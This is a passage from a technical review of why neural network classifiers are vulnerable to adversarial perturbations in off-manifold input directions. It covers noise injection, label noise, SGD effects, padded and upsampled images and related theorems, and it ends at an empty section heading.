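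For linear regression, the formula is exact. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) restates the well-known result that adding noise to every input coordinate is equivalent to ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weight vector. Adding noise to only the spare coordinates penalises only the spare weights. In the running example, where the spare weights v have length 3, noise with σ = 0.05 adds 0.0025 × 9 = 0.0225 to the average squared error. Setting v to zero removes this added error without affecting w, the weight on the data coordinate, whereas ordinary weight decay would shrink both v and w.

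Classifiers usually train on a different loss, such as the logistic loss, for which Bishop's penalty becomes ½σ²·p(1 − p)·‖∇⊥f‖², where p is the probability the network assigns to one of the two classes. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.003 at p = 0.997. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, without reducing its normal derivative. Higher confidence still lengthens the off-manifold step an attacker needs, as it does with longer training.

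Training with real noise also penalizes errors away from the data, which the derivative penalty does not. For the earlier example f = x − 100y², the penalty is zero, yet Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 in y produces an average squared error of about 0.19, which comes from the terms the expansion leaves out. He and colleagues describe off-manifold noise as an implicit extension of the loss because each noisy point keeps the label of its nearest point on the manifold, so the network trains directly on the function g(P(x)).

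Someone who does not know where the manifold lies can add noise to all the coordinates. When the codimension is large, this is almost the same as adding noise only in the spare directions. In the running example, equal noise in all 901 coordinates has, on average, 900/901 of its squared length in the spare directions.

Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, regard this as a drawback, because nearly perpendicular noise produces unlikely or uninformative training examples. The matching penalty they derive for noise tangent to the surface contains only the on-manifold part of the gradient. In their experiments on surfaces in three dimensions, noise that followed the surface improved generalisation when the surface was highly curved. But such noise leaves the normal derivative unconstrained, so it does not protect against steps off the surface.

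### Chance correlations in a finite dataset

If the noise is part of the data, it does not average out completely. Suppose a linear model has one data coordinate x and one independent spare coordinate with standard deviation σ, and the target depends only on x. Unless the target is exactly linear, the model makes an error on each example. These errors correlate slightly with the spare coordinate by chance, and least squares uses the correlation to lower the training error. If the errors have standard deviation s, the fitted spare weight has a typical size of

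s/(σ√N).

The √N appears because chance correlations weaken as the dataset grows, and the σ appears because a coordinate with smaller values needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the predictions.

He and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks of any depth. With Gaussian noise that is independent of the data coordinates, and N sufficiently large, the off-manifold weights at the minimum satisfy, with high probability,

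‖w_y‖ ≤ C/(σ√N),

where C depends on the target function and on the distributions of the data and the noise. If the target stays within δ of a linear function, C is proportional to δ. In one of their examples the target is x + 0.1·sin(πx), with σ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, and the fitted spare weight is 0.0066. The errors of the best linear fit have a standard deviation of about 0.044, so the formula above gives a typical size of 0.004.

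The table shows the bound for C = 1.

| Noise σ | Bound at N = 4,000 | Bound at N = 400,000 | N needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 40,000 |
| 0.005 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 4,000,000 |

Controlling the spare weight therefore requires far more than 1/σ² examples. With few examples, weak noise can be worse than no noise. Without noise, the weight in linear regression keeps its starting value, which is below 1 under common initialisations. With σ = 0.005 and N = 4,000, the training loss may be lowest at a weight of 3.2, and training moves the weight towards that value.

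Testing on data from the same noisy source would hardly reveal this, because a spare weight of size 1/(σ√N) adds only σ² × 1/(σ²N) = 1/N to the average squared error, or 0.00025 for 4,000 examples.

Drawing new noise each time an example is used avoids the problem. Any chance correlation then changes from one pass to the next, and over many passes the loss approaches its average, which is smallest when the spare weight is zero. Bishop's analysis covers this kind of noise in the limit of large datasets, so it has no 1/√N term.

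The number of spare directions matters too. In linear regression, each of the ℓ spare coordinates gets its own weight by chance, so the length of the vector of these weights grows roughly like √ℓ. With ℓ = 900, σ = 0.05, N = 4,000 and s = 1, that length is about 10, compared with about 1 at a common initialisation.

He and colleagues also trained linear networks with two, four and six layers by SGD for 500 passes, with σ between 1/32 and 1. The trained weights followed the same scaling in σ and N. They didn't try smaller σ because the weights would have converged too slowly.

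### Slow convergence, and when to stop

The same small variance makes learning slow. The curvature of the loss in a spare weight is σ², so the gap between the weight and its best value shrinks like e^(−σ²t), as in the formula of Advani and Saxe. Here t is the number of steps times the step size. At a step size of 0.01, reducing the gap by a factor of e takes 40,000 steps when σ = 0.05 and 4 million when σ = 0.005, compared with 100 steps for the weight on a data coordinate with variance 1.

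For deep linear networks, He and colleagues prove that the curvature governing these weights near the solution is also of order σ², provided σ is much larger than 1/√N. Their simulations confirm that the convergence time grows like 1/σ². In a ten-layer example with σ = 0.05, the weights drifted towards the origin and stayed there for about 60,000 iterations. The data weight then converged quickly, but the spare weight took another long period to converge.

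Whether to stop before that period ends depends on whether the spare weight is moving towards a better or worse value. With σ = 0.005, N = 4,000 and C = 1, the minimum can lie at 3.2, and stopping early is then the better choice. A weight that starts at 0.1 reaches only 0.4 by t = 4,000, long after the data weight has converged, but almost 3.2 by t = 200,000.

With σ = 0.05 and N = 400,000, the minimum lies at 0.032 or below. A weight that starts at 1 has fallen only to 0.91 by t = 40, when the fit to the data coordinate is already complete, and doesn't reach 0.04 until around t = 2,000. Stopping at t = 40 would therefore lose nearly all the benefit of the noise. He and colleagues likewise recommend stopping early if σ√N is well below 1 and the target is far from linear, but not if σ√N is well above 1 and the target is close to linear.

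Bishop's *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* finds close similarities between early stopping, explicit penalties and training with noise. But the methods differ when weights that the data doesn't constrain start out large. Early stopping leaves these weights near their starting values, while a noise penalty pulls them to zero.

Mini-batches might speed up the slow phase. In a small batch, the noise correlates by chance with the data coordinates, and He and colleagues prove that the relevant curvature can then be of order σ, which is much larger than σ² when σ is small. But their result is an upper limit on the curvature, and the correlations change sign from batch to batch, so much of the extra movement should cancel. In their test of a six-layer linear network with σ = 0.05 and batches of 50, the spare weights converged slowly under both SGD and full gradient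 descent.

### ReLU networks need far more data

He and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU networks, for which they have no theorem on noisy data. The target was a sum of three sine waves in three data coordinates. Two spare coordinates carried fixed Gaussian noise, and every first-layer weight on them started at 1. After 100 passes of SGD, they moved test points off the subspace by random amounts and recorded the average squared change in output. This average fell as either σ or N increased.

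Further runs covered networks with two, four and six layers and between one and ten spare directions. The squared change followed roughly

1/(σ²N^β),

with β between 0.33 and 0.46. For linear networks β is 1. The difference is large in practice. Halving the typical change in output means dividing the squared change by four, which takes four times as many examples for a linear network and about 32 times as many at β = 0.4. Reducing the typical change tenfold takes 100 times as many examples in the linear case and 100,000 times as many at β = 0.4.

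The exponent rises slightly with depth, from an average of 0.37 with two layers to 0.43 with six, and shows no trend with the codimension. He and colleagues conclude that the amount of data needed seems independent of the codimension. The fitted exponent alone doesn't establish this, because the codimension could still affect the constant in front, as it does in linear regression. The exponents may also partly reflect unfinished training, since with a fixed number of passes, networks trained on larger datasets take more SGD steps.

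These tests used random shifts, which are much milder than an attack. If there are ℓ off-manifold directions and the off-manifold gradient has length G, a random off-manifold step of length r typically changes the output by about rG/√ℓ, while a step of the same length along that gradient changes it by rG. The step along the gradient therefore has about 3 times the effect of a random step when there are ten off-manifold directions, and 30 times the effect when there are 900.

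### Accuracy and curved surfaces

Noise in every coordinate also moves examples along the manifold, so x + n keeps the label g(x) although the correct label at its new position is slightly different. This adds an error of order σ² on the manifold, while the squared change off the manifold falls like 1/(σ²N^β). He et al. call this the trade-off between accuracy and stability.

A rough calculation shows that ReLU networks need more noise than linear networks to become stable, and lose more accuracy as a result. With both constants set to 1, the sum σ² + 1/(σ²N^β) is smallest at σ = N^(−β/4). For N = 4,000, the best σ for a linear network (β = 1) is 0.13, which gives a sum of 0.03. For a ReLU network with β = 0.4, the best σ is 0.44 and the sum is 0.38, about twelve times larger.

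Even noise exactly perpendicular to a curved surface can contradict the labels. For example, suppose a circle of radius 1 is labelled +1 on its right half and −1 on its left half. Moving the point (1, 0) inwards by 1.2 takes it to (−0.2, 0), where the nearest point of the circle is (−1, 0). The noisy example is labelled +1 but the nearest data are labelled −1, so a network that ignores the off-manifold directions cannot fit both. Perpendicular noise cannot cause this conflict if it is shorter than the surface's reach, the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface. The reach of this circle is 1. He and colleagues require noise shorter than the reach, and warn that too much noise makes the optimisation problem ill-conditioned.

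The reach limits the total length of the noise, and independent noise in ℓ spare coordinates has a length of about σ√ℓ. With ℓ = 900 and a reach of 0.1, σ must stay below about 0.0033. If the noise is fixed in the data, N must be far larger than 1/σ² = 90,000, even for linear networks. Curvature therefore limits σ even when a small dataset needs a larger σ. He and colleagues suggest adapting the noise to the geometry of the surface, which requires knowing that geometry.

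### Attacks on networks trained with input noise

Recent work confirms that noisy inputs give some protection against adversarial attacks. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) combined Gaussian input noise (σ = 0.25) with correlated noise inside the network. The combination did better against attacks than either kind of noise alone, particularly when the attacks were strong.

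*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes random noise as effective in practice but obtains larger gains by optimising the distribution of training perturbations. We would expect this from the penalty, because with the 3,072 coordinates of CIFAR-10, a random step typically changes the output about 55 times less than an equally long step along the gradient. Random training noise therefore penalises large gradients much less than optimised perturbations do.

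Robust accuracy alone cannot show which part of the gradient the noise has reduced. An attack restricted to the off-manifold directions, like the one Melamed and colleagues ran on networks with smaller starting weights, would test this directly.

### Mini-batch noise and simpler networks

Mini-batch noise acts on the weights, not on the data, and it can make a network simpler. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) study sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once it enters them. In one such set, a given neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, so the neuron has no effect. In another, two neurons in the same layer are identical.

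Noise can pull the weights into these sets because it weakens as they approach. Consider a number that each step multiplies by 1.5 or by 0.5 with equal probability. Its average stays constant, but one step up and one step down multiply it by 0.75, so in a typical run it shrinks towards zero. For a single weight θ with an invariant point at zero, Chen and colleagues prove that the noise attracts SGD, which they approximate by a continuous process, if

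L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

where L is the loss and D measures the strength of the gradient noise. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

This condition can hold even when L″(0) is negative and the loss alone would push the weight away from zero. With L″(0) = −0.1 and D″(0) = 0.3, L″(0) + ½D″(0) is 0.05 and the weight collapses to zero. Doubling the batch size halves D″(0), which lowers the total to −0.025, and the weight moves away from zero. Chen and colleagues also found vanishing and redundant neurons in trained deep networks, and showed in a linear model that the collapse can improve generalisation.

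If the spare coordinates are exactly zero, two neurons can learn to respond identically to every input in the data subspace. Training doesn't change their weights on the spare coordinates, so those remain two different random vectors. With fewer distinct neurons, the network computes a simpler function on the data, but its off-manifold weights are as varied as before. The normal derivative shrinks only if the outgoing weights shrink as well.

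*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) offers a more direct link to robustness. The first layer multiplies its weight matrix W by the input x, so the same backward signal q determines both gradients: the gradient with respect to W is q·xᵀ, and the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀq. It follows that

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖∇_W f‖ / ‖x‖.

SGD tends to settle where the output is not very sensitive to the weights, meaning that ∇_W f is small at the training points. The inequality then bounds the whole input gradient there, including its off-manifold part. But W includes the frozen weights, so the bound is weaker if their initial values are large.

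It is also unclear how much mini-batch noise affects the final network. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Some experiments link gradient noise to sparser networks when the learning rate is large. In others, convolutional networks and transformers that switched from high to low noise during training reached the same solution as with low noise throughout.

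The available measurements of how batch size affects robustness come from adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 raised robust accuracy by 0.88 points in the setting without extra data. The paper's learning-rate rule halved the ratio of learning rate to batch size in this comparison, so robustness rose slightly as gradient noise fell. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), batches of 1,024 or 2,048 did about 1% better than 4,096, while 512 and 8,192 did slightly worse. Both effects are small, and neither result isolates gradient noise, because batch size also affects the statistics these networks use to normalise their activations.

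### Label noise

Most theory of label noise is about labels that receive a new random change at every training step. Once the network fits the true labels, the remaining gradient on an example is the random change multiplied by ∇_θ f, the sensitivity of the output to the weights. The weights settle where this sensitivity is small, so among the networks that fit the data, training drifts towards those with a small sum of ‖∇_θ f‖² over the training points.

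*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) shows that the drift caused by label noise moves networks toward simpler functions and takes longer than fitting the data. The effect disappears in ReLU networks with only one trainable layer. The theorems of Melamed and colleagues are about such networks, so label noise does not help in this way in their setting.

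In some models the drift does reduce the number of inputs or directions the network uses. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) considers linear models that write each input weight as a product of trainable numbers. Its experiment had 40 examples and 100 inputs, only five of which affected the target. Adding label noise for the first 1,000 steps led to a sparser solution. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) adds that label noise leads to sparse solutions even when the starting weights are large, whereas training from large weights without it does not. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) extends the theory to linear networks in which both layers train, and also finds sparser solutions, along with better generalisation.

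*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that label noise drives all the neurons to a single vector in a class of two-layer networks, so the output depends on only one direction of the input. This is the strongest reduction in the number of directions a network uses. But the proof assumes that every neuron starts in the span of the training data, so the weights have no component outside that span for training to leave frozen. The paper leaves low-dimensional data to future work.

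A single neuron with a frozen weight shows that label noise can help or harm robustness. Let f = u(ax + by), where b is frozen, and let the only training point be x = 1, y = 0 with target 1. The normal derivative is ub. Every solution has ua = 1, and label noise moves the weights towards the one with the smallest u² + a², which is u = a = 1 whatever the value of b. This reduces the normal derivative from 10b to b if training first reaches u = 10 and a = 0.1, but increases it from 0.1b to b if training first reaches u = 0.1 and a = 10.

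*Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues, 2021) replaced each label with a random one with probability p at every training step. A typical input then activated fewer neurons, and in some cases the test error also fell. The paper's theory covers only p = 1, where the labels carry no information and either the weights vanish or the neurons stop firing. Melamed and colleagues' bound on the off-manifold gradient grows with the square root of the fraction of active neurons, so cutting that fraction from a half to an eighth would halve the bound if nothing else changed.

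These studies measure sparsity and generalisation, not accuracy under adversarial attack. *CCAR* (2026) attacks networks trained with 40% label noise, using perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, but its aim is to evaluate a different training method, so its results don't isolate the effect of label noise.

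## Theorems and experiments on adding irrelevant input dimensions

The most direct way to test whether irrelevant input dimensions matter is to add some, keep the task the same and train again. Researchers can then compare accuracy on clean inputs, the number of training examples needed to reach that accuracy, and robustness to attack. In several of the experiments below, robustness falls while clean accuracy stays the same.

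The outcome also depends on what the added dimensions contain.

| Added input dimensions | Kind of direction they create |
|---|---|
| Border pixels with the same value in every image | Zero-variance |
| Copies or linear combinations of existing inputs | Zero-variance (for example, the difference between two copies is always zero) |
| Independent random noise | Label-irrelevant |
| Finer detail from higher-resolution photographs | A mixture, which may include low-variance predictive directions |

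Adding constant pixels or copies increases the codimension, but adding independent noise doesn't, because the data then varies in every new direction. This raises the intrinsic dimension along with the ambient dimension.

### Clean accuracy and the amount of training data

D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions*, tested noise dimensions and redundant dimensions separately. Their simplest task had 30 Gaussian input coordinates and two classes separated by a random plane. To these inputs they added either noise coordinates with standard deviation 0.1 or random linear combinations of the original 30. They measured data efficiency as the area under the curve of test accuracy against the number of training examples.

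Noise coordinates lowered data efficiency in all four models: a linear model, two networks with linear activations and a ReLU network. Redundant coordinates alone did not lower it, and they offset part of the reduction when added together with noise.

A calculation for the linear model explains both results. If there are more weights than examples, many solutions fit the data exactly. The one with the smallest weights makes predictions that depend only on inner products between examples. Adding p noise coordinates with variance σ² adds about pσ² to the inner product of each example with itself, but almost nothing to the inner product of two different examples, because independent noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The predictions are then approximately those of ridge regression on the original coordinates with a penalty of pσ².

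For example, 3,000 noise coordinates with σ = 0.1 give a penalty of 30, which equals the average squared length of the 30 original coordinates. The model fits part of each training label using that example's own noise, which doesn't help it predict new examples. Adding nine copies of the original coordinates multiplies their inner products by ten, which has the same effect as reducing the penalty from 30 to 3.

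The penalty can also help. D'Amario and colleagues describe a regression task with noisy targets where some amounts of added noise improve generalisation. But the dataset fixes the penalty's strength, so it will usually be too strong or too weak.

They found the same pattern in images. When they surrounded MNIST digits with noisy pixels, both fully connected and convolutional networks needed more training data to reach the same accuracy, although the convolutional networks needed far less overall. Enlarging the digits did not have this effect. When they placed digits on photographs, the convolutional network's accuracy depended noticeably on the amount of background at 20 training examples per class, but hardly at all with more examples. Changing the size of the network's filters did not remove the effect.

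They also trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, to recognise dog breeds. Setting the background pixels to zero improved data efficiency, while centring the dog and fixing its size made little further difference. Cropping each picture to the dog and enlarging it worked best, but this also gives the network more pixels of the dog, so zeroing the background is the cleaner test of how irrelevant pixels affect learning.

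These experiments measured accuracy without attacks. They show that redundant dimensions need not lower accuracy or increase the amount of training data needed, but they don't show whether the network ignores the zero-variance directions that redundancy creates.

### Off-manifold weights created by training

Small starting weights would remove the off-manifold sensitivity that comes from frozen weights, but *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) describes another source, which does not depend on the starting weights.

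Write s for the intrinsic dimension, so that d = s + ℓ. In their model the data form k clusters, each with its own label of +1 or −1. An example from cluster r has the form

M(μ_r + ξ) + ζ_r + ω.

Here μ_r is the cluster's centre in s dimensions and ξ is the example's deviation from it. The matrix M places this signal in the d-dimensional input space without changing distances, and ω is a small amount of noise. The term ζ_r is a random shift, with variance τ² in every coordinate, that all examples in a cluster share. Each cluster therefore lies near its own flat s-dimensional surface, and these surfaces are parallel.

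The network has two layers, both trained on the logistic loss. Haldar and colleagues apply a theorem by Lyu and Li: once the network fits the training data well enough, further training makes the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a max-margin problem, which asks for the smallest weights that give every example a label times output of at least 1. Up to an overall scale, these conditions imply

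w_j = v_j · Σ λ_i y_i a_ij x_i,

where w_j and v_j are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron j. The sum runs over the training examples, with inputs x_i, labels y_i and multipliers λ_i ≥ 0, and a_ij is 1 if neuron j is active on example i and 0 if not.

The starting weights do not appear in this formula. They are still part of the network, but they become negligible as the combination of training inputs grows. Projecting the formula onto the off-manifold directions removes the signal M(μ_r + ξ) and leaves

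ŵ_j = v_j · Σ λ_i y_i a_ij (ζ̂_r + ω̂_i),

where r is the cluster of example i and the hats mark off-manifold parts. Without shifts or noise, this is zero, so the frozen weights' share of the network vanishes in the limit of long training. With shifts, the off-manifold weights generally keep a fixed share however long training lasts and however small the starting weights were.

The network uses these directions because they help it predict the label. A shift identifies the cluster, and the cluster determines the label, both in training and on new examples from the same clusters. Haldar and colleagues call the directions off-manifold because they contain none of the s-dimensional signal, and they assume that a human would judge the label from that signal. But the data do vary along the directions spanned by the k shifts. The other off-manifold directions, at least ℓ − k of them, receive no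 weight in the limit except through the noise ω. The result therefore does not show that long training creates sensitivity to directions in which the data never vary.

### How the attack size depends on the codimension

Haldar and colleagues prove that a network trained to this limit correctly classifies a new example from the clusters with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−d/16). They also prove that, with high probability, successful attacks exist with sizes of at most the following order. Here c is the fraction of clusters with the rarer label.

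| Attack | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | s / (c√(kℓτ²)) | s√(2 log 2ℓ) / (cℓτ) |
| On-manifold | √s / (c√(k(2 + τ²))) | (√s + τ√(2 log 2s)) / (c(2 + τ²)) |

The assumptions limit τ² to the order of s/d. If τ² = s/d and s = 100, raising d from 200 to 2,000 lowers the off-manifold ℓ2 bound by only 27%, and the bound levels off as d grows further. The off-manifold ℓ∞ bound falls by a factor of nearly five over the same range and continues to fall towards zero.

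A variant of the running example shows why the norms behave differently. It has one example of each class, at x = 1 and x = −1, and each has a random shift with τ = 0.01 in every spare coordinate. The max-margin linear classifier places its boundary halfway between the two examples. The table gives typical distances from an example to the boundary.

| Spare coordinates ℓ | Shortest ℓ2 attack | Shortest ℓ∞ attack |
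|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 1.02 | 0.17 |
| 9,000 | 1.20 | 0.028 |
| 90,000 | 2.35 | 0.011 |

A classifier that ignored the spare coordinates would have a distance of 1 in both norms throughout. Using the shifts increases the ℓ2 distance, because they move the classes further apart, but reduces the ℓ∞ distance by a factor of about 90, because an attacker can change every coordinate slightly. The added dimensions therefore make this classifier less robust in the ℓ∞ norm but not in the ℓ2 norm.

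Two-layer ReLU networks can be more vulnerable than this linear classifier because both ℓ2 bounds also shrink as the number of clusters grows. This happens both on and off the manifold, so it is not specific to irrelevant input dimensions.

The theorem applies only when the intrinsic dimension is above two million, even with two clusters, because of the constants in its requirement that cluster centres be nearly perpendicular. Its bounds are upper limits on the size of the smallest successful attack, so a falling bound doesn't prove that the smallest attack shrinks.

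### Simulated clusters and padded digits

Haldar and colleagues tested the trends predicted by the bounds on 1,000 simulated examples with an intrinsic dimension of 100. As they raised the ambient dimension, the size of the ℓ2 attack needed to cut accuracy to 10% followed those trends. When the attack could move in any direction, a growing part of it pointed off the manifold.

The ℓ∞ size of on-manifold attacks also fell towards zero, even though the bound levels off. The paper attributes this fall to how M was generated, with the data subspace at a random angle to the coordinate axes. A step along the subspace then also spreads over all the coordinates, so a small ℓ∞ size is not evidence that an attack leaves the manifold.

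Smaller starting weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly, but smaller starting weights clearly helped against off-manifold attacks in the experiments of Melamed and colleagues, whose data had no off-manifold variation. The two accounts together predict this difference, because small starting weights remove sensitivity left over from initialization but not sensitivity that training learns from the cluster shifts.

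They also put a grey border around MNIST images. A border three pixels wide enlarges a 28 × 28 image to 34 × 34, adding 372 pixels that have the same value in every image. As the border grew, smaller ℓ2 perturbations were enough to reduce a convolutional network's accuracy, until the effect levelled off. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks also fell on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

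The ℓ2 result is good evidence that ordinary training does not make a network ignore irrelevant dimensions, because the border adds no information, leaves the distances between images unchanged and doesn't enlarge the attacker's ℓ2 budget. The ℓ∞ result is weaker evidence, because the same limit per pixel allows a larger total change when there are more pixels.

However, the theorem doesn't explain the padding result. The border is identical in every image, so it contains no cluster shifts. In the max-margin formula, a pixel fixed at 0.5 gets a weight equal to half the neuron's bias, so the border pixels together act as an extra bias. Weights left over from initialization could also contribute to the result, especially after only ten epochs of training. A third possible cause is that a convolutional network applies the filters it learned on the digit to the border. The experiment doesn't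 separate these three causes.

### Gradients grow with input size before training starts

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trace the problem to how networks are initialised, without assuming anything about the data. They consider the gradient of a logit, the score a network gives a class before converting scores to probabilities.

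The gradient of the logit with respect to one input coordinate is a sum over all paths from that coordinate to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active, and zero otherwise. Standard ReLU initialisation gives each weight mean zero and variance 2/(number of inputs to the neuron), and about half the neurons are active. The expected squared contribution of a path is therefore the product of 1/(number of inputs) over its neurons.

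This product is also the probability that a random walk, which starts at the logit and moves backwards by choosing one of each neuron's inputs at random, follows the path. Every walk ends at some input coordinate, so the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1. The contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the expected squared ℓ2 length of the gradient is 1 for any architecture or image size.

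If the connections treat all input coordinates alike, each entry of the gradient typically has size 1/√d, and the sum of the entries' absolute values grows like √d. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε changes the logit by about ε times this sum. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels on each side makes √d eight times larger, and so makes the attack eight times more effective. The effect of an ℓ2 attack of fixed size does not change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scale the size of the ℓ2 attack with √d to keep the average change per pixel constant, which makes ℓ2 attacks more effective in higher dimensions too.

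The proof assumes that weights in different layers are independent and that whether a neuron is active does not depend on the weights. Training breaks these assumptions, so the researchers tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. They also spread out each filter's input points so that the filter covered a similar part of the image at every size.

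Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability to ℓ∞ attacks rose with it. This increase is avoidable, because a network that first averaged each block of copied pixels would be exactly as robust to ℓ∞ attacks as the same network without the averaging is on the small images. Ordinary training did not find such a solution, but adversarial training came close, making the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability essentially the same at every image size.

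On training images, the gradient of the loss shrank during training and stopped depending on image size, while on test images it grew and scaled as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training points, networks tend to return to the gradient properties they had at initialization. Confident predictions on training images make the loss gradient small even if the logits are very sensitive to the input, so a small gradient there doesn't necessarily mean that the network is insensitive.

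### Photographs at different resolutions

Padding and copying are artificial, so researchers have also compared the same photographs at different resolutions. Haldar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. Accuracy was about 99%, but robustness to ℓ∞ attacks fell as resolution rose. The number of input coordinates grew 25-fold, while an estimate of the intrinsic dimension, based on distances between neighbouring data points, rose only from 20.9 to 22.8.

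Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran a much larger comparison. They used datasets of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), dishes of food (Food-30) and synthetic images labelled by the generator that made them (ResynthDB). They reduced every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained a separate network at each size. They did this for four architectures, each with ordinary training and with three defences (adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising), which gave 192 networks.

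They measured the mean squared change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, needed for attacks to succeed on 90% of the correctly classified images. The table gives this value for the most robust network at the smallest and largest size, and the equivalent ℓ2 size, √(d × mean squared change).

| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 → 400 pixels | Reduction | ℓ2 size, 64 → 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
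| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ → 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ → 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6-fold | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ → 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 23-fold | 0.93 → 1.2 |

For VegSeed, this is a typical change of 6.6 out of 255 brightness levels at the smallest size and 1.7 at the largest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension grows, but the ℓ2 norm of the required perturbation increased on all three datasets.

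Both descriptions are correct because the number of coordinates grew 39-fold, so the same change to every pixel has an ℓ2 size 6.25 times larger at 400 pixels than at 64. If a network used only the content of the small image, averaged over the extra pixels, the required change per pixel would stay the same. The calculation for untrained networks suggests instead that, for a fixed gap between logits, the required ℓ2 size would stay the same, and the mean squared change per pixel would therefore fall 39-fold. The results in the table lie between these two cases.

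On Food-30, the required ℓ2 size rose for all 16 combinations of architecture and training method. The results on ResynthDB were less consistent. For an undefended ResNet-50, the mean squared change fell 132-fold and the required ℓ2 size fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

The same study also casts doubt on a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. Several theorems show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class spreads out enough over the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the dimension grows, which violates this assumption. The estimate required heavily augmented data. They leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks themselves.

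### What else changes with image size

Higher resolution adds information as well as coordinates. In the 2026 study, clean accuracy was typically lower at low resolution, so the extra pixels were relevant to the label. The largest reduction in the table was for ResynthDB, where the network must recognise traces left by an image generator. These traces may well be in fine detail that downsampling removes, which would mean they lie in low-variance directions that help predict the label.

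This is less of a concern for dogs and churches, where accuracy was already about 99% with small images. But a nearly constant estimate of the intrinsic dimension doesn't show that the added directions are irrelevant. Distances between neighbouring images depend mostly on the directions with the most variation, so the estimate can easily miss faint detail that a network uses.

Extra detail in images can also help. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated their experiment with ImageNet photographs, merging similar classes into 12 broader ones. This time they started with images 256 pixels wide and shrank them. Adversarial training achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size images than on the smaller ones. Discarding pixels is therefore not necessarily a good defence, even though networks trained in the ordinary way become more vulnerable as the number of pixels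 grows.

A larger image also changes the effective architecture, because a filter of fixed size covers a smaller part of the object. The spread-out filters in the CIFAR-10 experiment were designed to avoid this. One of the four architectures in the 2026 study uses CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures with captions. It resizes every image to 224 pixels before encoding it, so the encoder receives the same number of inputs at every resolution. Without a defence, the required mean squared change on Food-30 still fell 6.5-fold. A larger input layer cannot be the cause in that case, but the added detail or the resizing step could be.

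Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers in *It Is All About Data* and describe a similar difficulty across the field. Most studies analyse one property of the data at a time, although properties such as dimension and class separation are hard to change independently. They also report that higher-dimensional inputs require more examples to train a robust model, and more than are needed for accuracy alone.

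Studies that vary image resolution can show that networks trained on larger images tolerate less change per pixel, but not how much of this is due to irrelevant dimensions. Padding images or copying pixels supports a stronger conclusion. The added coordinates contain no new information, so any loss of robustness must come from how the network handles them. An attack restricted to the padded border, or to differences between copies of the same pixel, would measure the contribution of those directions separately.

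## How the shape of the data surface affects the decision boundary

Padding an image changes the codimension but not the shape of the data surface. Shape matters too, because dimension alone is a poor guide to how hard a dataset is to classify. Any finite dataset lies on a one-dimensional curve. For example, a smooth curve could join the 70,000 images of MNIST in random order. The intrinsic dimension would then be 1, but the task would be no easier, because the curve would be extremely long, turn sharply at almost every image and switch from one digit to another tens of thousands of times. Low dimension helps only if the surface is also not too large or too sharply curved, and if the classes stay apart.

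### Curvature, reach and separation

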